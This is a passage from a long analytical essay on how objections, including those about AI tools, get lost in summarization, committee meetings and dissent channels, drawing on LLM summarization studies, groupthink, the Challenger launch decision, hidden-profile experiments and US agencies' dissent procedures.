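Every model represented the self-described minority less well than it represented everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, whatever their writers thought of them, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly formed groups, so the bias was real, but it is harder to say whether it was large. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in their overall scores. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), and an average score does not show how often a view was left out entirely.

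The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10 percent. People who felt they were in the minority often hedged, with phrases like "I'm not sure", and the researchers suggest that hesitant opinions are easier for a model to overlook. If so, models may also overlook workplace objections, because people who doubt a tool often say so as cautiously as OpenAI's testers did.

Collecting more comments may not help much. In the main test, summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100 and then levelled off. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses a remedy that includes working out how common the opinions are. The remedy can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models but works less consistently in smaller ones, which an organization may be using if it wants to keep staff complaints on its own computers.

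One safeguard is to have another model check the summary for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this on clinical notes, using a checking model that was already in use and had been instructed that omissions were not errors. The model flagged 16 percent of the notes with something missing. Deleting that instruction lowered the figure to 13 percent, and telling the model to report omissions raised it to 26 percent. All three versions also flagged 12 percent of the complete notes, so even the best version was only about twice as likely to flag an incomplete note as a complete one. By comparison, the informed screener in the earlier example was 4.5 times as likely to pass on a valid objection as a mistaken one.

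Missing items are harder to notice than wrong ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions, with two wrong answers added or two right ones deleted. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, caught 71 percent of the wrong additions but only 10 percent of the deletions. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B caught 86 percent of the additions and 38 percent of the deletions, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary answers for each list that was already complete. These are older models, but the imbalance remained with a frontier model as the reviewer. This is probably because a reviewer can check a statement by looking for its support but has to go back through all the material to find what is absent.

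Software designed to find omissions can outperform a system built on a general-purpose language model. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 AI-written hospital summaries. When the specialized system chose the ten most likely candidates for each summary, both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. When a system built on GPT-5-mini chose the candidates, both did so in only 12. However, the clinicians often disagreed about which omissions mattered. At least one confirmed 141 of the specialized system's 250 candidates, but both confirmed only 71.

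A low omission rate is ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI tools that write medical notes, found very few omissions, which could mean that the tools rarely left out anything important or that the study's method dismissed real omissions. The researchers checked 40 of the dismissed candidate omissions and judged three to be real. The panel had dismissed a quarter of the 40 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, a reason that an earlier check of 15 had not found.

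A small check of the objections that a model filtered out could miss the valid ones. If a tenth of the filtered objections were valid, a random sample of 15 would contain no valid ones about 21 percent of the time. With a sample of 40, this would happen less than 2 percent of the time.

It would be worse to skip the comments and ask a model what staff would probably object to. *DOCKET* (2026) asked models how proposed US regulations should change and compared their answers with what real commenters had written. The models mostly raised points that government and industry had made. They rarely raised those of labor unions, advocates or individuals, even when researchers told them to adopt a particular persona.

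Another approach is to show decision makers a selection of the original comments. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies rules for choosing a small set that represents everyone. Under the best known rule, justified representation, a group that shares an opinion has a claim to be represented if it has at least as many members as the number of commenters divided by the number of places. With 200 commenters and seven places, that takes about 29 people. The dialysis nurses might be numerous enough, but a single radiographer who has noticed a fault in one scanner would not qualify. These rules treat opinions as preferences that deserve a fair share of attention, but one person's objection may matter because it is correct.

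*Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) proposes linking every statement in an AI summary to the quotes behind it and having the software point out comments that don't fit the main themes. It adds that if the software routinely raises disagreements, no individual has to face the social consequences of doing so. The proposal is meant for research teams and is untested, and a manager who sees every odd comment may soon stop reading them. The links seem easier to justify, because a hospital manager who read that "some staff raised concerns about dosing" could open the comments and see how many came from the same ward.

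## The meeting where the decision is made

A manager who is convinced by the dialysis nurses' comments may still have to take them to a committee, because one person can rarely withdraw a tool that a whole hospital uses. Somebody then has to raise the objection at the meeting, and the others have to be willing to reconsider what they were about to do. Most research on how groups treat objections predates AI, and the best-documented case is a space shuttle launch. Most experiments that include AI in group decisions date from 2023 or later.

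### Groupthink and mindguards

Irving Janis wanted to know why capable advisers agreed to plans as poor as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically.

Janis thought cohesion was the most important condition for groupthink but not a sufficient one. Groupthink also required structural faults or a stressful situation, such as an outside threat or a recent failure. The structural faults included isolation from outsiders, a leader who announces a preference early, members with similar backgrounds, and no set procedure for comparing options.

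He listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and never question the group's morality. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their own doubts quiet, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. Some members act as mindguards, protecting the group's confidence as a bodyguard protects a person.

Janis's main example was Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who did not pass on strong objections to the invasion from three officials outside the group. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, played a similar part when he told the adviser Arthur Schlesinger to stop pressing his doubts because the president had made up his mind.

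A mindguard, unlike the informed screener in the earlier example, stops whatever would disturb the group, and well-supported objections usually disturb it more than weak ones. So a mindguard could do worse than a filter that discards objections at random.

### How the theory has fared

Groupthink was already famous when Won-Woo Park reviewed the evidence in *A Review of Research on Groupthink* (1990), but he found only 16 empirical studies. They partly supported Janis, though none showed that cohesion by itself had a significant effect. In Carrie Leana's *A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model* (1985), members of cohesive groups held back less information than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they trust.

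The evidence on leaders and structure is better. The groups in Leana's study discussed fewer options when the leader pushed a solution early. In his 1989 reanalysis of Janis's cases, Clark McCauley found that isolation, similar backgrounds and a leader who promoted one option predicted groupthink, while cohesion did not. A committee chair could act on this by speaking last and inviting someone who uses the AI tool.

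Another criticism, made by Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), is that Janis's sample of cases was too small and selective for such a general theory. He worked mostly from well-known fiascos, with a few successful decisions for contrast. Anyone who searches the records of a disaster for people who kept quiet will probably find some. To show that their silence contributed to the disaster, a researcher would also have to count how often people kept quiet before decisions that turned out well.

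In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), Roderick Kramer re-examined two of Janis's cases using records that Janis had not had. Kramer concluded that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had consulted more outsiders than Janis thought and had relied more on their own judgment than on any group consensus. If so, livelier argument among the advisers might not have changed the decisions much.

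### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one booster rocket because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. According to Astronomy magazine, social scientists compared the launch decision with Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink and found significant similarities. The engineers were objecting to a plan that other people had made, and no AI was involved in the decision.

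The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch might be only 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and soot had leaked past some of them. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

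Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Others asked Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, to quantify the danger, and he could not. George Hardy, a senior engineering official there, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was in effect inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch.

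Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching, using a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favor. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision among themselves.

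At about 11 p.m. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects office, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he had said what he had to say and that managers were entitled to decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the call, and Marshall's managers told him that the decision was not his concern.

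Lund explained in his testimony why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Columbia's engineers had a similar problem 17 years later, when managers wanted them to prove that they needed pictures of the wing. An organization considering an AI tool may face the same question of who has to prove their case. A handful of worrying cases will rarely be enough to prove that the tool is dangerous, but they may be enough to delay it if its supporters have to show that it is safe.

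### The officials who never heard

The people with authority over the launch knew little or nothing of the argument:

| Official | What he heard before the launch |
|---|---|
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | At about 7 p.m., that Thiokol had a concern; at about 5 a.m., that it had been resolved, with a signed fax recommending launch |
| Arnold Aldrich, shuttle program manager | In a late-night call from Mulloy and Reinartz, that bad weather might delay recovery of the boosters, but nothing about the O-ring dispute |
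| Jesse Moore, head of space flight | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had suggested early in the evening that Reinartz alert Aldrich and bring Lucas into the discussion. Reinartz agreed at the hearings that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas said the same, but only after the accident, when it would have been hard to say anything else.

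Another objection grew weaker on launch morning as it was passed along, though nobody withheld it. Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad could damage the shuttle's tiles. Rocco Petrone, who headed the responsible division, told colleagues at the site to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them said that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. Aldrich remembered hearing that the ice posed a small additional risk that nobody could quantify. The ice did not cause the accident, and the Commission criticized both Rockwell's ambiguity and NASA's response. Asking Rockwell for a plain "go" or "no-go" would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

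### Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she thought managers had broken rules to meet a schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the archives changed her mind. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the accident was a mistake, not misconduct.

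Many of the apparent violations turned out to be NASA's normal procedures. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, for example, Marshall imposed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it before each flight. At NASA, a constraint meant that the part needed an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of the result, but to the commissioners this sounded like ignoring a safety rule. The phrase "acceptable risk," which had alarmed one commissioner, appeared in the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle.

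Vaughan's account centers on how engineers gradually came to accept O-ring damage, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. After a flight with damaged O-rings, engineers would analyze the damage and conclude that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, that level of damage became a precedent, and later they accepted somewhat more. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced the analyses that supported the earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they also made repairs that seemed to work, such as adding heat-resistant putty.

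Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy to explain why nobody outside this group stopped the flights. She means that the way an organization divides and condenses information can conceal how serious a problem is, even if nobody is hiding it. In NASA's flight reviews, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top level. Aldrich's testimony supports her explanation. He found that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have brought it to his office. The Commission was less forgiving and said that NASA had minimized the joint's problems in briefings and reports.

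Groupthink and Vaughan's account explain different parts of the story:

| Fact | Groupthink | Vaughan |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and managers approved flights with damaged O-rings for years | Explains little, since they had many meetings and plenty of time to reconsider | Each approval made the next one easier |
| Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' recommendation | Direct pressure on people who disagreed | Managers were used to trading safety against cost and schedule |
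| Nobody answered when Reinartz asked for disagreement | Self-censorship that others took for agreement | Engineers accepted that the decision belonged to people above them |
| Aldrich did not hear about the dispute | Reinartz and Mulloy acted as mindguards | Under NASA's rules, as they understood them, they did not have to tell him |

The late-night call to Aldrich is the best test between the two explanations of his ignorance, and the evidence is what Vaughan's account would predict. Soon after a long argument about safety, Mulloy talked to Aldrich about parachutes and recovery ships, which on its own looks like strong evidence of mindguarding. But NASA's launch criteria required a discussion of the weather where the boosters would land, and they set no limit for O-ring temperature. Mulloy also testified that he regarded the O-ring question as one for his own level, which Thiokol and Marshall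 had resolved.

Lovingood's advice is harder for Vaughan to explain. He worked in the same office as Reinartz, under the same rules, and he thought Aldrich should know that Thiokol might recommend a delay. The rules therefore left Reinartz a choice. Reinartz may still not have been shielding anyone, since Thiokol had withdrawn its objection by the time of the call.

Groupthink also fits the teleconference less well than its popularity suggests. The participants worked for a contractor and its customer, sat at three sites and disagreed openly, which does not sound like a close-knit group avoiding conflict. The Commission gave a simpler explanation, that Thiokol's management gave in to accommodate a major customer. An AI vendor's engineers could face similar pressure if a large client wanted to launch soon.

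If Vaughan is right, outspoken members are not enough to protect a committee that reviews an AI tool. Suppose the committee accepts an error rate of 2 percent in one quarter, 2.5 percent in the next and 3 percent in the one after. Each increase looks small, and a member who agreed to 2.5 percent will find it awkward to call 3 percent intolerable. The committee would notice the drift much more easily if it compared each quarter with the limit it set before introducing the tool.

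### Facts that only one member knows

Even without pressure or precedent, a group can overlook an objection because only one member knows the relevant fact. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile experiments, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. A group must choose among several options, and each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favor a poor option, and members can identify the best one only by combining their unshared facts.

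Suppose four people are deciding whether to keep the hospital's dosing tool. All four know the same three advantages, and each also knows of a different fault. Every member sees three points for the tool and one against, although together they know of three points for it and four against. A simple model based on Stasser and Titus's work shows what is likely to happen. If each person mentions any given fact with probability $p$, the chance that a fact known to $n$ people comes up is

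$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.4$, each advantage has an 87 percent chance of coming up and each fault has a 40 percent chance. The group will discuss an average of 2.6 advantages and 1.6 faults, so the tool will look good even though nobody has concealed anything. All four faults will come up in fewer than 3 percent of meetings.

Mentioning a fact may not be enough, either. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, cite research showing that people discount information that goes against their first preference and find information more persuasive when someone else confirms it. If a nurse is the only person in the room to have seen a fault, no one else can confirm it, and colleagues who already favor the AI's recommendation are likely to discount it.

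Real groups do badly at this task. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the shared information than of the unshared, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had full information. Groups did better when more of the unshared information came out.

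In the experiments, strangers usually work on a problem with a known answer. Colleagues may know whom to ask about dialysis, which should help. But they may also have reasons to withhold information, and the typical experiment leaves those reasons out.

### Assigned and sincere dissenters

One of Janis's remedies was to appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the group's preferred option. There is some evidence that this helps. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were more satisfied.

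A sincere dissenter seems to work even better than a devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared the two in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They tried three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. A person who really disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three. The listeners may have taken the argument more seriously because they knew the dissenter would not drop it when the exercise ended.

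In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied what information 201 employees and managers looked for when making decisions in groups. Groups that agree tend to ask for information that supports their choice. Real disagreement among the members counteracted this tendency more effectively than a devil's advocate did.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hidden-profile task. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with disagreement did significantly better, even if every member was wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. They did better still if one member favored the right candidate from the start.

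A mistaken objection can be useful in a meeting, which the earlier arithmetic of screening missed by counting it only as a burden on the decision maker. A nurse who is wrong about why the tool fails may still prompt a pharmacist to mention something that matters. If everyone already has the relevant facts, though, a mistaken objection may just make the meeting longer.

An organization can't order someone to disagree sincerely, so it should look for people who already do. A chair could ask members to write down their view of the tool before the discussion, then invite the person with the most doubts to speak first. If nobody has doubts, assigning a devil's advocate is a reasonable fallback.

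### When the group has an AI adviser

Groups do not necessarily check an AI's advice better than individuals do. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI model's recommendations more than individuals did, whether the recommendations were right or wrong, but were more confident when they overturned a wrong one. The hidden-profile research suggests that groups may rely on the AI more because everyone can see its recommendation, while a doubt about it may occur to only one member.

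The same team then used a language model as the devil's advocate in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Some versions argued against the AI's recommendation and others against the group's majority opinion. The team found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately. It usually added little to the perceived workload. These are early results with older models, but they suggest that a devil's advocate in such a meeting should challenge the tool's advice directly, not just the majority opinion.

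More recent experiments have used language models to facilitate the discussion, with mixed results. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) had 1,475 people in 281 groups choose a city for a sporting event in a hidden-profile task. An AI facilitator (GPT-4o) got groups to share more information, mostly by drawing in the least active members. But neither the AI nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

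Córdova and colleagues had better results with 138 groups of three, who chose among candidates for a faculty job. Without help, 33 percent of the groups unanimously chose the right candidate. With an AI facilitator, 57 percent did, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. The AI did not know the candidates' ratings. It summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate by suggesting an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. Because the AI did all three in the same groups, the experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed.

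Some of the gain may also come from groups agreeing more often, not from their being better at spotting the right candidate. Only unanimous groups could count as correct, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the AI. If half of the unaided groups had been unanimous, for example, this would mean that at least 80 percent of the aided ones were. The share of unanimous groups that chose correctly would then have risen only from about 65 to 70 percent. (The 50 percent is an assumption.)

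The task was also made easier because each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups started with the kind of disagreement that had helped in Schulz-Hardt's experiment. A committee whose members all like the tool would be a harder test.

### AI support for a junior member

The members of these groups had equal status, unlike a nurse in a room full of managers. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to recreate that imbalance with 96 Korean participants. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior". Instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one, and the juniors believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay. The groups decided by text chat whom to promote and which contractor to hire.

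Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, a language model (GPT-4o) posted its own counterarguments to the majority view every eight turns, usually as gentle questions. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. Lee and colleagues expected the channel to protect juniors best, because nobody could tell whether a post came from the junior or the AI.

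The juniors' average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, went the other way:

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors with the private channel typed more text but did not send more messages, and the increase in text was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The seniors' ratings hardly changed. Across all conditions, about 80 percent of final decisions matched what the seniors preferred.

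The interviews suggest why the AI's own counterarguments appeared safer. The seniors often dismissed the AI's posts in both versions, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing when the group ignored an argument the AI had come up with, and could feel less alone in disagreeing. But when the AI posted the junior's argument, the junior watched the group ignore it and could not defend it without revealing whose it was. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn, and one complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal.

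The relay hid the junior's identity, but it also made a sincere objection look like a routine one from a devil's advocate. If Nemeth's results apply here, this made the objection much less persuasive.

The counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalized, but not safer to disagree than they had felt without AI. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and the tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either version improved the decisions. A junior who could be fired for objecting might still prefer a relay to saying nothing, especially after approving the wording, as Lee and colleagues recommend. They also suggest requiring every member to reply briefly to a counterargument before the group votes. They haven't tested this, but it would at least make the objection harder to ignore.

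## Dissent channels that bypass the chain of command

A dissent channel lets an objector reach someone with authority when a manager won't pass the objection on. This second route helps most when different people control it, as the earlier example of two parallel chains showed. The older American channels, some of them half a century old, were built for disputes about foreign policy, reactors, spacecraft and intelligence, not AI.

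### Five government channels

The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of a protest signed by staff against the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970. President Nixon called a senior official to demand that the department fire the signers. The department did not fire them, and in February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). The Open Forum, a staff group, objected that the early procedures did not require anyone to act on a dissent. When the department formally created the channel in April 1972, it made the Secretary's Policy Planning Staff responsible for acting on the messages.

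Any State Department employee who is a US citizen can use its Dissent Channel, and the department promises each message "serious, high-level review, and response", according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). No supervisor has to approve the message. A substantive reply is normally due within 30 to 60 working days, and the disputed policy stays in effect in the meantime. A 1998 version of the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* reserved the channel for substantive foreign policy and excluded management issues, so a consular officer who thought software had wrongly flagged one visa applicant would probably have to complain elsewhere.

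The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, has separate channels for objecting to drafts and to settled positions. An employee who disagrees with a draft while colleagues are signing off on it can file a non-concurrence (NRC, 2020). Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, which a panel normally examines (NRC, 2023). The rules for both channels predate a much faster timetable that the agency introduced in March 2026.

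After the Columbia accident, investigators recommended giving authority over technical requirements to engineers not funded by the shuttle program. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which are funded separately from the projects they check. Project staff can also file a formal dissent if they think a decision is wrong enough to raise with a higher manager. If there is time, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on and where they differ. The next manager up decides, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator, who runs the agency.

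A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' joint judgment on a major question. An agency that disagrees can have its own view printed in the document, but an analyst who disagrees with their own agency has no similar right.

| | State Dissent Channel | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent | Note in an intelligence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
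| Who may file | US citizen employees | Employees who write, review or sign the draft | Most employees and contractors | Project staff | An agency |
| Who receives it | Policy Planning Staff, for senior officials | An executive above the document's signer | The head of the responsible office or region | The next manager up | Readers of the estimate |
| Can managers block or edit it? | No | No, but a program manager checks eligibility | No, but a program manager checks eligibility | No | Other agencies cannot remove it |
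| Is a reply due? | Yes, normally in 30–60 working days | In writing if the filer asks; the goal is 11–15 business days | In writing; the goal is 11–21 business days | Yes, with no fixed deadline | No |
| Does the decision wait? | No | Normally | The position is already in force | If possible, but a manager may proceed at risk | No |
| What protects the filer? | Discipline for retaliation or for revealing the author | A ban on reprisal | A ban on reprisal; a manager can file for someone who wants confidentiality | A right of appeal; technical authorities have separate funding | The agency puts its name to the view, not the analyst |

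### How much control the objector keeps

The NRC's procedures make it hard for an intermediary to reword an objection. A supervisor can comment on a non-concurrence, but only in a separate part of the form. A panel reviewing a differing professional opinion must first summarize the issues and ask the filer to agree to the summary. A similar step would have let the radiographer in the earlier example, whose report about an old scanner became "user reports accuracy issue", correct the entry.

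The filer can also suggest panel members, and the panel normally includes one of the people suggested. No member should have authority over the filer, and the agency tries to leave out anyone who helped form the disputed position. But the panel only advises, and the head of the office that produced the document normally makes the decision. The person responsible for the disputed document therefore still judges the objection, as happened with Horizon and the Dutch memo, but must give written reasons. An employee can then appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners, but a contractor cannot.

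Some disagreement can still disappear from the file. An employee who does not want to sign a draft can ask to be removed from the list of signatories, and the agency then deletes their signature box from the official copy. The supervisor is supposed to tell the other signatories about the disagreement, but it does not count as a non-concurrence, so nobody owes the employee an answer. If an employee files a formal non-concurrence but eventually agrees to sign, the final document does not mention the objection. The agency keeps the form with the document, but someone who read only the document would think everyone had agreed from the start.

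### Faster answers at the nuclear regulator

A draft normally waits until a non-concurrence is resolved, so one employee can hold up a license or a rule. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences used to take 59 business days and that the NRC did not always meet its goal of 135 business days for differing professional opinions. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Congress had already told the agency to keep any delay proportionate to the safety significance of the dissent. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended quicker reviews and more ways to settle a dispute without escalating it.

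Since 6 March 2026, the agency has aimed to finish reviewing a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21. Some of the time saved comes from changes that should not make the reviews worse. Reviewers now work only on the dissent instead of fitting it around their normal duties, and the agency first checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Objectors also benefit from a quick answer, especially when the disputed position is already in force.

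The time allowed for differing professional opinions has been cut sharply, though. The old 135-day schedule allowed 20 days for screening and informal settlement, 10 for choosing a panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. The entire review must now take less than a third of the time the panel once had for its report. The agency tried the new process on two cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they don't show whether reviewers can examine a difficult dispute about an established position within a month.

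The agency also ranks each dissent by its safety significance and gives more resources to the higher-ranked ones. This works if the ranking is right, but an employee may be objecting because colleagues have underrated a danger. The 2023 rules asked filers to rate the safety significance themselves as high, medium or low. A high rating from the filer and a low one from the agency would be a reason to look more closely.

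### Who files, and what happens to them

Very few people use these channels. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff formally contest about ten or fewer. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the State Department averaged almost nine dissent messages a year over an earlier period, with a record of 33 in 1977. The Congressional Research Service says more recent numbers are hard to get because the messages are sensitive and often classified.

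Like a low override rate, a low number of filings can have good or bad causes. For this reason, Harrison's (2018) internal review of the NRC's channels, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, rejected the number of filings as a measure of effectiveness. Some of a channel's main benefits may even come when nobody files, because a manager who knows that an employee could take an objection further has a reason to listen.

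The NRC Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) found that staff strongly believed filing a differing view would harm their careers. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a later survey of people who had formally objected. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 percent reported verbal abuse. Only 32 percent said their views had been fully considered before the decision. The Inspector General's office substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews.

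Another survey from the same period had much more favorable results. The NRC (2014) contacted the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there. Nine replied, and all nine said management had heard their views. Eight were satisfied with the panel's knowledge and independence. But the survey would have missed anyone who had left the agency because of how managers treated them. Management may also have heard the respondents' views without fully considering them.

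A percentage can be almost meaningless when very few people file dissents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that 100 percent of the responses in 2016 described negative consequences from filing a differing professional opinion. The advocacy group acknowledges that this shows only that at least one person felt this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had removed the response figures from the study it released because there were so few filers that readers might have identified them.

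The study, which the NRC released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns, but it did not find conclusive evidence that reprisal was pervasive. Congress later required the NRC to report on its response to the study.

A poor review after a filing is not always retaliation. Someone who already gets on badly with a supervisor may be more likely both to file and to receive a poor review. Comparing filers' reviews before and after filing with those of similar colleagues would help distinguish retaliation from existing conflict, but ten cases a year provide little data. The study was still right to treat perceived retaliation as seriously as actual retaliation, since employees who expect it may stay silent even if they are mistaken.

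Formal protections for dissenters also depend on what leaders do. In January 2017, about 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent against a ban on travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". In October 2026, *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the administration had limited the board's power to challenge removals and other adverse personnel actions, on the grounds that the secretary of state has the final say. The change covers personnel actions in general, but it would weaken the appeal of a dissenter who lost their job.

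NASA staff have also worried about their protections. In July 2025, current and former employees published the Voyager Declaration, which objected to any change to the technical authorities made for reasons other than safety and warned of a growing culture of silence. Many signed anonymously.

### Whether a channel just absorbs dissent

Critics object that a channel can absorb dissent without changing decisions. An employee who might have gone to Congress or organized colleagues instead writes a memo, receives a polite reply and goes back to work. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed the channels at six federal agencies. Its report *Stifling Dissent* (2020) found that many employees considered the channels a waste of time, and it found few public examples of a dissent changing a policy.

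The October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons supports the critics. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in a printed note, and the Energy Department rejected the claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for enriching uranium, which was a key piece of evidence. The dissenters were right, and their objections were in the document before the invasion in March 2003. But a public version reduced the dispute about the tubes to what "most" specialists thought and what "some" believed. Its readers could not tell that the "some" included the Energy Department, which had the government's leading experts on enrichment.

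A decision can also go ahead after a dissent has reached the decision makers. In a 2026 paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff proposed new criteria for judging whether an inspection finding is more than minor. They disclosed in the paper that they had considered a non-concurrence about this screening, so the commissioners could see that somebody had disagreed. The commissioners approved the changes on 25 March (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

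Defenders of these channels say they are valuable even when they don't change the decision. The senior managers and staff Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep its channels even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing. That may be fair to employees, but a channel that never changed a decision would fit the critics' description.

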